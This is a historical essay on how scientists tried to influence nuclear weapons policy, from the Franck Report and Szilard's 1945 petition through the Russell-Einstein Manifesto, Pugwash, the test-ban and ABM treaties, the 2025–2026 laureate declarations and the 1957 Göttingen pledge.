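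Breit's scheme protected priority much as Weisskopf's had. But a few editors could now stop a paper whatever its author wanted, so the scheme didn't depend on each laboratory trusting all the others. The war had also changed what physicists thought was reasonable. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

The secrecy may have mattered a good deal. German physicists measured carbon's absorption themselves, got it wrong, and spent the war trying to obtain enough of a rare form of hydrogen to use instead. Weart writes only that publishing Fermi's figure might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war, which seems about right, because the German project had other problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a case study of Szilard by Katja Grace, announced in *New report* (2015), because he is reputed to have foreseen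 a dangerous technology and successfully reduced the risk. The withheld carbon result is probably the best support for that reputation. But the silence also gave a clue to the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American physicists no longer published on fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

### The Franck Report

The main fear behind the American project was that Germany would get the bomb first. The University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory had worked out how to produce plutonium, and by the time Germany surrendered in May 1945, its job was largely finished and its scientists had time to discuss what came next. At Los Alamos, people were hurrying to assemble the bombs, and few questioned whether to continue, according to Nina Byers in the CERN Courier.

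James Franck, a German Nobel laureate who had tested gas masks for the Kaiser's army, headed the Chicago laboratory's chemistry division. He had taken the job on the condition that, if America got the bomb first, he could give his views on its use to someone at the highest level of government. Franck's grandson, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2010), takes this story from *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), Alice Kimball Smith's history of the scientists' movement.

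The laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, put Franck in charge of a panel on social and political questions. The other members were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Szilard. Franck began writing the panel's report on 5 June 1945. Four days earlier, the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials who advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, had already recommended dropping the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Rabinowitch drafted the text, and the panel finished it on 11 June.

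*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued first that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself. Physicists elsewhere knew the basic science, and the Soviet Union almost certainly had uranium. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and eight to ten to draw level. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.) The report also argued that a larger stockpile would not keep America safe, because a rival who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, and American industry was concentrated in a few cities.

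The remaining option was an international agreement. Franck and colleagues believed that every great power would dread nuclear war, so "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" could prevent an agreement. In game-theoretic terms, they thought the powers were in an assurance game. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that restraint depended on, and that the arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after". Other countries would hardly believe that a nation which had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it wanted to abolish it.

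The Franck Report proposed instead that the United States demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations, and offer to renounce it if other countries would join in supervising a ban. If Japan then refused an ultimatum, the United States could still use the bomb with the approval of its allies and its own public. But if an international agreement was out of reach, the report advised against even a demonstration, because it would prove to everyone that the bomb worked. It would be better to let rivals enter the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork".

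The Franck Report was just as clear that "no paper agreement can be sufficient." For enforcement, it suggested either rationing uranium ore, with inspectors living at the mines, or tracking every pound mined.

Compton and Franck took the Franck Report to Stimson's office, found him out of town and left it there. Compton attached a note objecting that a failed demonstration would prolong the war and cause more deaths. He also thought the world might not make sacrifices for peace unless it had seen what the bomb did to a city.

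### The scientific panel's answer

Stimson's advisers had heard of the idea of a demonstration before the Franck Report reached them. Compton had raised it at an Interim Committee meeting on 31 May, and the committee had asked its scientific panel whether any demonstration was likely to end the war. The panel consisted of Compton, Lawrence, Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. It replied on 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), that it could propose no such demonstration and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The panel's members acknowledged that their colleagues disagreed with one another, and added that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems.

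The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data, questions whether four physicists were the right people to judge how Japan's leaders would react, and doubts that they all agreed. Just after Hiroshima, a friend of Lawrence's recorded that Lawrence had favoured a demonstration and had debated it with the others for about an hour. After Japan's surrender, when the bomb seemed to have worked, Lawrence wrote that the discussion had lasted perhaps ten minutes. The earlier account may be more reliable because it was recorded before the surrender.

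The Interim Committee reaffirmed its recommendation on 21 June. William Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005) shows from the original documents that George Harrison, Stimson's assistant, summarised the Franck Report's main arguments for him five days later. The scientists had more success with their proposal to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, which both camps supported. The committee endorsed it, and at Potsdam on 24 July Truman told Stalin that America had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not mention that it was atomic, so the exchange fell well short of the frank discussion the scientists had wanted.

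### The petition and the poll

Szilard then tried to reach President Truman directly. His first draft, dated 3 July, asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the current phase of the war, and 59 people at the Chicago laboratory signed it. He sent copies to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos with a cover letter comparing scientists who kept silent to Germans who had failed to protest against the Nazis. To win more support, he weakened the text. The final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities involved.

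Seventy people signed this version, counting Szilard, though some accounts give 68. The softer wording gained only 11 names. Of the seven members of the Franck committee, only Szilard and Nickson signed. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the petition spread quickly at Oak Ridge until the army stopped it on the grounds that it implied a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Edward Teller considered supporting it, but Oppenheimer talked him out of it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, worked to keep the petition from Truman, who never saw it.

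The signatures were more credible than most because signing was risky. Officials later drew up lists that classified the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition from the archives, infers that officials meant to use the lists for retaliation.

Compton also arranged a poll of the Chicago scientists. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Farrington Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections that took part.

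| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a "military demonstration in Japan", then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese observers, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in war | 16 | 11% |
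| 5. Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

(Daniels dated the vote Thursday 18 July, which was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) places it before the first bomb test on 16 July, so Thursday 12 July is more likely.)

People have disagreed ever since about what the 46 per cent wanted. Compton regarded the destruction of a city as a kind of "military demonstration", and on that reading of option 2, Hiroshima was what most scientists had asked for. But a voter could equally have pictured a bomb on a remote naval base. The words "before full use" suggest something short of destroying a city, and the United States bombed Nagasaki only three days after Hiroshima, which left Japan little time to reconsider. Both sides can cite a large majority, since about 87 per cent chose an option that allowed full use if Japan kept refusing to surrender, and 85 per cent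 chose something other than immediate use in the most effective way.

The poll was a good way to learn what people privately thought, since they voted with a number in an envelope and didn't have to worry about their colleagues' opinions. But it didn't inform those colleagues, because section chiefs showed the questions to people individually, and Daniels collected every copy and had it destroyed. A Chicago chemist might know that his friends were uneasy, but not that only 23 of 150 voters had chosen unrestricted use, or what people at Los Alamos thought. Congress, the public and the allied governments didn't know there was anything to discuss.

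### Would publicity have changed the decision?

There are good reasons to think it would not. The Interim Committee had considered a demonstration before the Franck Report was written, and its members preferred to use the bomb. According to Burr, the historian Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that he would use it. Robert Norris describes the president's "decision" as one not to override existing plans. After Hiroshima, Gallup found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombing. Franck and his colleagues had hoped that the public would oppose the bomb, because polls showed that Americans opposed using poison gas on Japan. But people were unlikely to object to a weapon that seemed to have just ended the war.

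Other historians, including Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin, think the outcome was less fixed and argue that Truman made a real choice between different kinds of diplomacy and warfare. If so, it matters that, as Wellerstein notes, nobody presented him with the option of a demonstration. Ralph Bard, the under-secretary of the navy, broke with the Interim Committee's position in late June and asked for a preliminary warning to Japan, so at least one senior official was open to persuasion.

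Publication before August 1945 would also have revealed to Japan that the bomb existed, which would have served as a warning whether or not publication persuaded Truman. Every other government would have learned that the bomb was nearly ready, which Franck and his colleagues wanted to avoid if there was no hope of an agreement. Truman would most likely have used the bomb anyway, after a more public argument and without complete surprise.

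It is harder to say whether a demonstration would have prevented the arms race. Stalin had not given his bomb project high priority before Hiroshima. Afterwards he complained that the balance of power had been destroyed, and put the project under Lavrenti Beria, the head of his secret police. This fits the Franck Report's prediction that surprise use would start a race. But the historian David Holloway, whom von Hippel quotes, argues that Stalin would have wanted a bomb anyway, as a source of power and a symbol of Soviet technology. Soviet spies had also told him about the American project long before Truman did. If Holloway is right, the great powers were closer to a prisoner's dilemma than Franck and colleagues believed, and a demonstration on a barren island would have shown Stalin what he needed to build.

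### The campaign of 1945 and 1946

Once the bomb was public knowledge, the scientists could speak openly about it. Those at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and elsewhere formed local associations, which joined in November 1945 and soon became the Federation of American Scientists. Rabinowitch helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December.

Their first target was the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted to govern atomic energy in peacetime. It allowed serving officers to hold the top positions and set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. The House Military Affairs Committee planned to hold only one day of hearings on it, in October. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed the bill, as they had endorsed the bomb's use in June, but this time their colleagues could disagree in public. Opponents wrote to newspapers, visited congressmen and obtained a second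 day of hearings. Truman's support for the bill faded and it stalled. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative that put civilians in charge.

In January 1946, Rabinowitch asked the army to declassify the Franck Report for use in the campaign for McMahon's bill. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that the censors demanded eight changes, several of them purely political. In one passage they had changed, Franck and his colleagues feared that early unannounced use might make other nations see America as "a nascent Germany". The *Bulletin* printed the censored text in May 1946, nearly a year after the decision it was meant to influence.

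Truman signed the McMahon Act on 1 August 1946. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, although Congress added a committee of military advisers and kept strict rules on secrecy. The scientists deserve part of the credit, because they had asked for something specific and the people who could grant it were listening. But White House and budget officials also disliked the May-Johnson bill, which gave the president too little control over the new agency, and the Senate wanted its own committee on the subject. The campaign was also easier than the one the scientists had wanted to wage in 1945, because Congress could settle the matter by passing a law, without trusting a rival to do the same.

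A State Department board that included Oppenheimer proposed an international authority to run uranium mines and the most dangerous plants. If a nation was then caught operating its own, others would have clear warning of its intentions. The department published this plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, on 28 March 1946. Part of the plan relied on "denaturing", the addition of other isotopes to nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs, which Franck and colleagues had also suggested. Within two weeks the department had to ask Groves to assemble a group of project scientists to assess how much safety denaturing offered.

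Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to negotiate at the United Nations, presented a revised version on 14 June. It added punishments that no country could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded by proposing a treaty that would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own project while America stayed armed. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed America before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Each government was asking the other to restrain itself first. In the two-lab game, the side that does so gets nothing if the other then races.

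In July the US Navy exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll while the talks continued. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but a Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from taking effect. The American scientists had lobbied hard for international control, and many senators and newspaper readers knew their arguments well. Soviet physicists were not free to run a similar campaign, so only one of the two governments that had to agree faced public pressure.

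## The Russell-Einstein Manifesto, Pugwash and nuclear arms control, 1955 to 1972

While Stalin lived, Soviet physicists had almost no contact with Western colleagues and took no part in the public arguments that followed Hiroshima. After Stalin died in March 1953, Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, began planning a conference for scientists from both sides. He worked with Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in London who had left the bomb project in 1944. Rotblat (2001) recalls in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that by 1955 they had an agenda but had not yet held a conference.

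On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive dust from the test, called Bravo, fell on a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, one of whom later died. Rotblat worked out from Japanese measurements that the bomb had produced far more fallout than the public had been told to expect, and he published this although the British government tried to stop him. He also told the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who gave a radio talk on the danger, "Man's Peril", to more than six million listeners on 23 December 1954.

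### Eleven signatures from both sides

Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who as Frédéric Joliot had turned down Szilard's plan to withhold fission results in 1939, admired the talk. He was now a Communist and president of the World Peace Council, which followed the Soviet line on disarmament. He suggested a conference to prepare a joint statement. But Bone, in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, found from Russell's letters that Russell wanted a short declaration by a few eminent people with "no common political complexion".

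Signatories from one side would have been easier to recruit, but readers on the other side would have learned very little from their names. In 1950 the World Peace Council issued the Stockholm Appeal, a petition to ban nuclear weapons, and claimed hundreds of millions of signatures. Western governments ignored it. The Soviet Union had the larger army and far fewer bombs, so a ban would have suited it, and a Communist who signed showed only his loyalty. Russell thought that a purely Western text would be just as worthless in Moscow. In Lewis's terms, everyone would have known about a one-sided document, but it would have indicated different things to different readers.

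In April 1955 Russell sent Einstein a draft and a list of 15 possible signatories. Einstein replied on 11 April that he was "gladly willing to sign", and died a week later. Russell heard of the death on a flight to Paris and thought the plan was finished, until he found Einstein's letter waiting at his hotel. Only five of the 15 signed, according to McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*: Max Born, Leopold Infeld, Joliot-Curie, Cecil Powell and Hideki Yukawa. Percy Bridgman, Hermann Muller, Linus Pauling and Rotblat also signed, which made eleven with Einstein and Russell.

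The refusals show how hard it was to assemble a politically mixed list of signatories. The American chemist Harold Urey told Russell that he didn't mind Communists from Communist countries but disliked those from democratic ones. The Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn objected that the East had misused peace resolutions for propaganda. Soviet academicians praised the plan warmly but declined to sign. Russell adds in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* that Niels Bohr wanted nothing to do with the plan, and that Lord Adrian, the president of the Royal Society, agreed with its principles but found the text too eloquent.

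The signers were therefore less politically balanced than Russell had hoped. Infeld, from Poland, was the only one who lived under a Communist government. But several of the signatures mattered more than their number suggests, because the signers had accepted things their own side disliked. Russell wrote in the text that it was "illusory" to hope that banning nuclear weapons would make war safe, since both sides would build them again as soon as fighting began. A ban was the main demand of Joliot-Curie's movement, so to keep him, Russell added a paragraph that welcomed one as a first step. This worried Muller, who, like Western governments, wanted any cuts to be balanced.

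After Einstein died, nobody could change the wording without losing his signature, but Joliot-Curie kept asking for changes. His deputy, Pierre Biquard, arrived in London at half past eleven on the night before publication, and some time after midnight he and Russell settled on footnotes. One specifies that mankind should renounce war "as a means of settling differences between States", wording that presumably left room for revolutions, and Muller also got a footnote.

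### What the manifesto asked for

Russell released the text on Saturday 9 July 1955 at Caxton Hall in London. He had booked a small room because he feared that few journalists would come, but by the day he needed the largest. The covering letter in his press release, *A statement on nuclear weapons* (1955), shows that he also sent the text to heads of state and asked each for a public opinion on it.

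Most of *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) is about the consequences of a war with hydrogen bombs, which the signers thought might end the human race. They tried to change what each government thought it could gain from war. If nobody could win, there was nothing to gain by striking first. Their only request to governments was a resolution at the end, which urged them "to realize, and to acknowledge publicly" that a world war could not serve their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully.

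The phrase "acknowledge publicly" expressed an idea close to the centre of Russell's plan. In February he had told Einstein that neutral governments should get both blocs to agree simultaneously that war could serve neither of them. Each side might already have believed this, but it had no assurance that the other did. Russell hoped that India would lead this effort, but its government backed away in March.

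Governments eventually made a similar admission. In November 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and the five largest nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022. The statement did not require any of them to give anything up or take any particular action. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and warned other countries of terrible consequences if they interfered.

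The historian Jason Dawsey observes in the National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* (2023) that the manifesto moves from the end of the world to a rather moderate appeal to the world's leaders, and offers ordinary readers little to do. The manifesto didn't ask anyone to stop testing bombs, and according to Bone, Russell was still reluctant to press for that in 1955. Its one definite request was for scientists to meet in a conference, which they could do without waiting for a treaty.

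### The Mainau Declaration

Six days later, 18 Nobel laureates issued a similar warning from Mainau, an island in Lake Constance. Max Born and Otto Hahn, the chemist who had discovered fission, organised it and deliberately invited only scientists with Western sympathies. The 18 included Arthur Compton, who in 1945 had attached his objections to the Franck Report. Born, Muller and Yukawa signed both texts.

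The laureates conceded that fear of nuclear weapons might be preserving peace for the moment, but called it a delusion to rely on that fear for long. They said nations must renounce force even as a last resort or "cease to exist". Within a year, 52 laureates had signed.

Surprisingly, part of the case for a Western list came from Infeld, who had told Born in Berlin that a declaration by Western scholars, unmixed with known Communists, would be extremely important. Hahn refused to sign Russell's text because he thought its Communist signatories would damage his own project. Both men were thinking about what would persuade Western readers, and they may well have been right about them. Russell thought the restriction had left the declaration "somewhat emasculated". Soviet leaders could see from a Western list that Western scientists were afraid of war, but the list gave Western leaders no evidence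 about opinion in Moscow.

The Mainau signers had more Nobel Prizes than the signers of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, but they had no plan for what to do next. Hahn had hoped that scientists' appeals would bring political leaders to negotiate. The Max Planck Society's *Science's appeal against war* acknowledges that this hope went unfulfilled while the arms race grew.

### Pugwash and the value of private meetings

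Russell took two years to arrange the conference. He planned to hold it in New Delhi, but cancelled after the Suez crisis and the Soviet invasion of Hungary in late 1956. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton had earlier offered to host it in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia fishing village where he had a house. Some of the organisers had taken his letter for a hoax, because Captain Pugwash was a cartoon pirate on British television, but after the cancellation they returned to his offer.

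Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash in July 1957. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* lists seven Americans, three Soviets, three Japanese and one Chinese. Rotblat thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement. The Western and Soviet scientists seemed at first to disagree about how dangerous fallout was, but they soon found that they had only calculated the danger differently, and they wrote a joint report.

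*Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement* (Rotblat 1998) describes the argument that followed over what to do next. Russell wanted large meetings that would pass public resolutions. Leo Szilard, who had refused to sign the conference's public statement, wanted small private meetings on immediate political problems. A committee voted narrowly for Szilard's format. Most later workshops had 25 to 30 people around a table, with no journalists or official delegations, and participants usually did not have to reach agreement.

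Although the movement began with a press conference, its private meetings could create common knowledge among the participants without an outside audience. Privacy let a Soviet physicist explore an idea that his government had not approved, or an American admit that his own country's proposal was weak. Because many of the same people returned, they could find out whose word was reliable.

The meetings were useful only if governments did not control them, and both the Soviet and British governments tried to. At the first meeting, a Soviet interpreter added party propaganda to a speech by Alexander Topchiev, the head of the Soviet delegation. Rabinowitch, who had grown up speaking Russian, pointed this out and gave the correct translation. In 1960 Topchiev formally invited Pugwash to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat persuaded the committee to refuse, and Topchiev later thanked him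 privately for opposing the proposal. A British Foreign Office official complained that Rotblat ignored the Foreign Office's advice and suggested replacing him.

Soviet participants could not speak as freely as Western ones, but they had better access to power than most academics. The Soviet Academy of Sciences sent some of its best people, including the physicists Lev Artsimovich and Igor Tamm and the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev. Anyone could lobby in the United States, but an idea had to get past Congress, the armed services and several agencies. Very few people could reach the Soviet leader, but if one of them convinced him, policy could change quickly. Matthew Evangelista built much of *Unarmed Forces* (1999), his study of these East-West contacts, on this difference.

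### Pauling's petition

Linus Pauling, a chemist who had signed Russell's text, instead collected signatures by the thousand. In May 1957 he and two colleagues in St Louis drafted an appeal for "an international agreement to stop the testing of nuclear bombs" as a first step towards disarmament. About 2,000 American scientists signed within weeks. He then collected signatures abroad, and in January 1958 he gave the United Nations a list of 9,235 scientists, including 37 Nobel laureates. The total later passed 11,000.

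Unlike Russell's text, Pauling's called for a specific act, an end to nuclear bomb tests. Governments could agree to this, and each could largely check that the others complied because large explosions above ground can be detected from far away.

Some of the 9,235 signatures are better evidence than others of what scientists believed. The list included 2,875 Americans (31 per cent) and 3,769 scientists from socialist countries (41 per cent). The Soviet Union already supported a test ban, so an East European professor risked nothing by signing and might have risked something by refusing. The American signatures are stronger evidence of belief because Americans who signed could expect trouble.

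At a press conference in June 1957, President Eisenhower remarked that the protests looked almost organised and that some of the scientists were outside their own field. In 1960 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which investigated Communist influence, demanded that Pauling name those who had helped him gather signatures. He refused because he expected reprisals against them. The senators threatened to charge him with contempt, which could have meant prison, but never did. The signers' names were already public, so the subcommittee was after the organisers. If it had succeeded, the next organiser would have found it much harder to recruit helpers.

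There is some evidence that the agitation had an effect. Later in June 1957 Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller told Eisenhower that continued testing would let them develop bombs with very little fallout. According to the minutes, Eisenhower replied that the country faced a very difficult state of world opinion and could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". The minutes don't show how much of that opinion was due to Pauling's petition. Jawaharlal Nehru had already called for a halt to testing a month after Bravo, three years before the petition.

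The Soviet Union announced a halt to nuclear testing in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests. The United States and Britain stopped at the end of October, and the three countries observed an informal moratorium until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing with little warning.

### The test ban of 1963

The obstacle to a formal ban was underground testing. An underground explosion sends out waves much like those of a small earthquake, so seismologists need nearby stations to tell the two apart, and sometimes inspectors have to visit the site. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides met in Geneva and designed a network of about 180 stations. New American data soon suggested that the network would miss more explosions than the experts had thought. The United States therefore wanted inspections on Soviet territory, which Soviet leaders regarded as spying.

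At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed a way round this. Each country would host sealed automatic seismographs, or "black boxes", which would record without foreign staff and reveal any tampering. In December Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy offering to accept three such stations and two or three inspections a year. Khrushchev had taken up an idea from a private meeting within three months, as Evangelista's account of Soviet policy would predict.

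But Kennedy's negotiators had been asking for eight to ten inspections and would not go below seven. The governments gave up on a complete ban, and on 5 August 1963 they signed a partial one that prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Each side could already detect the prohibited tests from outside the other's borders, so the treaty needed no black boxes or inspectors. Pugwash usually gets credit for this treaty, but the treaty left out black boxes, the idea that historians can trace most clearly from Pugwash to a head of government.

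The best testimony in the scientists' favour comes from Solly Zuckerman, a British government scientist who took part in the negotiations. He said that pressure from Pugwash had "played a real part in pushing us along". He was in a position to know, but he was speaking in public, nearly thirty years later, about people he admired. McMaster University credits Pugwash with a "crucial role", which seems too strong.

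Lawrence Wittner gives more weight to protest. In *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), the second volume of his history of the disarmament movement, he uses government records to show how often officials worried about public opinion. History News Network's *Einstein, Russell, and the Bomb* (2005) similarly argues that the manifesto influenced policy mostly indirectly, by encouraging a campaign that changed it. One of its examples is Norman Cousins, who helped lead the main American group against nuclear testing and carried messages from Kennedy to Khrushchev.

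Other historians explain the treaty almost without scientists. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, and they began looking for something to agree on. Talks on a ban had been going on since 1958, and the crisis explains why agreement came only in 1963. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), sees the treaty as part of a wider settlement to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. Kennedy also hoped that it would hinder China. Both superpowers had just completed large series of atmospheric tests and could continue testing underground, so they gave up comparatively little.

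The treaty's terms support a mixed explanation. Pauling and most of the protesters had objected mainly to fallout, and the treaty ended nearly all fallout from the three countries that signed. The scientists who wanted to slow the development of weapons got much less, because the United States and the Soviet Union each conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. Public alarm seems to have forced governments to act on fallout, and they chose the form of test ban that least disturbed their weapons programmes. The Bravo test had started that alarm, and declarations helped to spread it.

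The Norwegian Nobel Committee announced Pauling's Peace Prize on 10 October 1963, the day the treaty took effect. *Life* magazine called the award "a weird insult from Norway".

### Missile defence and the treaty of 1972

The contacts between scientists probably mattered more in the argument over missile defence, where the Soviet side had to change its view of its own interests. By the early 1960s, American specialists had begun to think that a system for shooting down incoming missiles was undesirable, though most people still thought the opposite. If one country can intercept 100 warheads, its rival can restore the balance by building 100 more, usually for less than the interceptors cost. Both have then spent a great deal and are no safer. A defence also works best against the few missiles that survive a surprise attack, so a country that builds one may look as if it is planning to strike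 first.

Jack Ruina, who had directed research on missile defence for the Pentagon, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented this argument at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. The Soviet participants were unconvinced, but some continued the discussion in a smaller Soviet-American study group that grew out of Pugwash and met for years. In June 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, put the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who answered angrily that defence was moral and offence immoral.

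Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors per site. A defence that small could not protect a country, so both accepted in practice that they would remain vulnerable to each other.

Evangelista argues that the meetings helped persuade Soviet scientists, who then carried the argument to their leaders. Emanuel Adler had made a broader claim in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). He described American strategists and scientists as an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share a body of knowledge and a view of what policy should follow from it. They had worked out the theory of arms control in the late 1950s, brought it into Kennedy's administration and taught it to their Soviet counterparts. If Adler is right, the experts changed what governments thought their interests were, so saying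 that governments followed their interests is not a full explanation.

A sceptic can reply that governments had a choice of experts and listened to the convenient ones. James Cameron, in *The Double Game* (2018), finds that President Nixon had little faith in the theory of mutual vulnerability and accepted limits mainly because Congress was turning against the cost of defences. In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop the American system, and the vice-president cast the deciding vote. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to accept limits, since their system around Moscow worked poorly and they feared what American engineers might build if unrestrained.

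These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Cameron explains Nixon's decision better than Adler does, but a Soviet government that still believed what Kosygin had said in 1967 would hardly have agreed to leave its cities open to attack. Scientists also helped create the opposition Nixon faced. Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, physicists with long experience of weapons work, explained in *Scientific American* in 1968 how cheaply an attacker could defeat the proposed system. Other scientists argued against it before Congress and in the cities that were to host the missiles.

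Experts had much less success when they asked for something both governments disliked. Many of the same people warned against putting several warheads on one missile, but the 1972 agreements did not restrict it. Governments did not complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has still not come into force. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

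### The laureates' declaration of 2025

In July 2025, on the eightieth anniversary of the first atomic test, about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear specialists met in Chicago, with Pugwash among the organisers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published their statement as *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). It borrows its closing appeal from Russell and Einstein but is otherwise much more practical than their manifesto. It calls on nuclear states to involve at least two people in any decision to use the weapons, to keep meaningful human control as they adopt AI, and to forgo massive spending on missile defence. By the autumn, 129 laureates and 44 experts had signed, according to Physics Today's *Nobel laureates issue declaration for the prevention of nuclear war* (2025).

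Pauling had asked for one thing, whereas the Nobel Laureate Assembly made so many recommendations that readers might have trouble saying which mattered most. Pugwash's report on the assembly (2025) counts nine, the University of Chicago counted 13, and the assembly itself counts 14.

The most urgent item concerned New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, which allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and was due to expire on 5 February 2026. The signers asked both governments to begin negotiating a successor immediately and to respect the limits in the meantime. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. A conditional promise like this can work in an assurance game, but Russia had suspended inspections under the treaty, so neither side could check the other as closely as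 before. The United States had not formally accepted the offer when the treaty expired.

At a meeting of laureates in Lindau on 1 July 2026, the physicist David Gross said that arms control treaties no longer bound the United States or Russia, and that China was building up to match them. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Appeal Nuclear Disarmament* (2026) also reports his estimate that the chance of nuclear war is about 2 per cent a year. At that rate civilisation has an even chance of lasting 34 years, because 0.98 to the power of 34 is about 0.5. The 2 per cent is a judgement, and halving it would roughly double the period, to 69 years. Gross also argued that deterrence has no stable outcome among three or more nuclear powers. Game theory does not establish this, although the experiments with larger groups suggest that restraint gets harder to coordinate as the number of players grows.

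Two weeks later, another group of laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican and warned that combining AI with nuclear weapons was eroding human control over the weapons (Diaz-Maurin, 2026, *AI for peace*). The declaration they signed in Rome calls for disarming "the next arms race, both AI and nuclear" (Adibuah, 2026, *Experts, scholars sign Rome declaration for AI, nuclear disarmament*).

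## Pledges to refuse weapons work, from Göttingen in 1957 to the AI weapons pledge of 2018

The Mainau Declaration of 1955, organised by Otto Hahn and Max Born, asked governments to act. In April 1957 Hahn, Born and 16 other West German physicists signed the Göttingen Declaration, which also included a promise not to work on nuclear weapons. Scientists can keep such a promise whatever governments do, so it should be more credible than an appeal. It is weaker evidence of their commitment if nobody was going to ask them to build a bomb. Even a sincere refusal stops a project only if nobody else can do the work.

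### The Göttingen declaration

In 1956 American troops in West Germany were acquiring tactical nuclear weapons, smaller bombs for use on the battlefield, and the West German government wanted them for its own new army. Members of a nuclear physics working group that advised the government, including Hahn and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, first tried to prevent the plan through private discussions, according to the University of Göttingen's *The "Göttingen Manifesto"*, but they failed. On 5 April 1957 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told journalists that tactical nuclear weapons were basically a further development of artillery, and a week later the eighteen physicists published their declaration.

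In 1957 the Göttingen scientists explained that a single tactical nuclear weapon could do as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb, and they advised West Germany to give up all nuclear weapons. They said that whatever the government decided, none of them would take part "in any way" in "the production, the tests, or the application of atomic weapons" (translation by the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science), but that they would keep working on peaceful atomic energy.

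The government could not easily dismiss the Göttingen signatories. Besides Hahn, they included Werner Heisenberg, Walther Gerlach and other veterans of the German uranium project. A West German bomb programme would have had trouble starting without them.

Adenauer replied that the physicists lacked the knowledge to judge such questions because they had not come to see him. On 17 April he received five of them, and his generals briefed them on the military situation. In a joint statement afterwards, the government confirmed that West Germany would not make nuclear weapons and therefore had no reason to ask the physicists to help.

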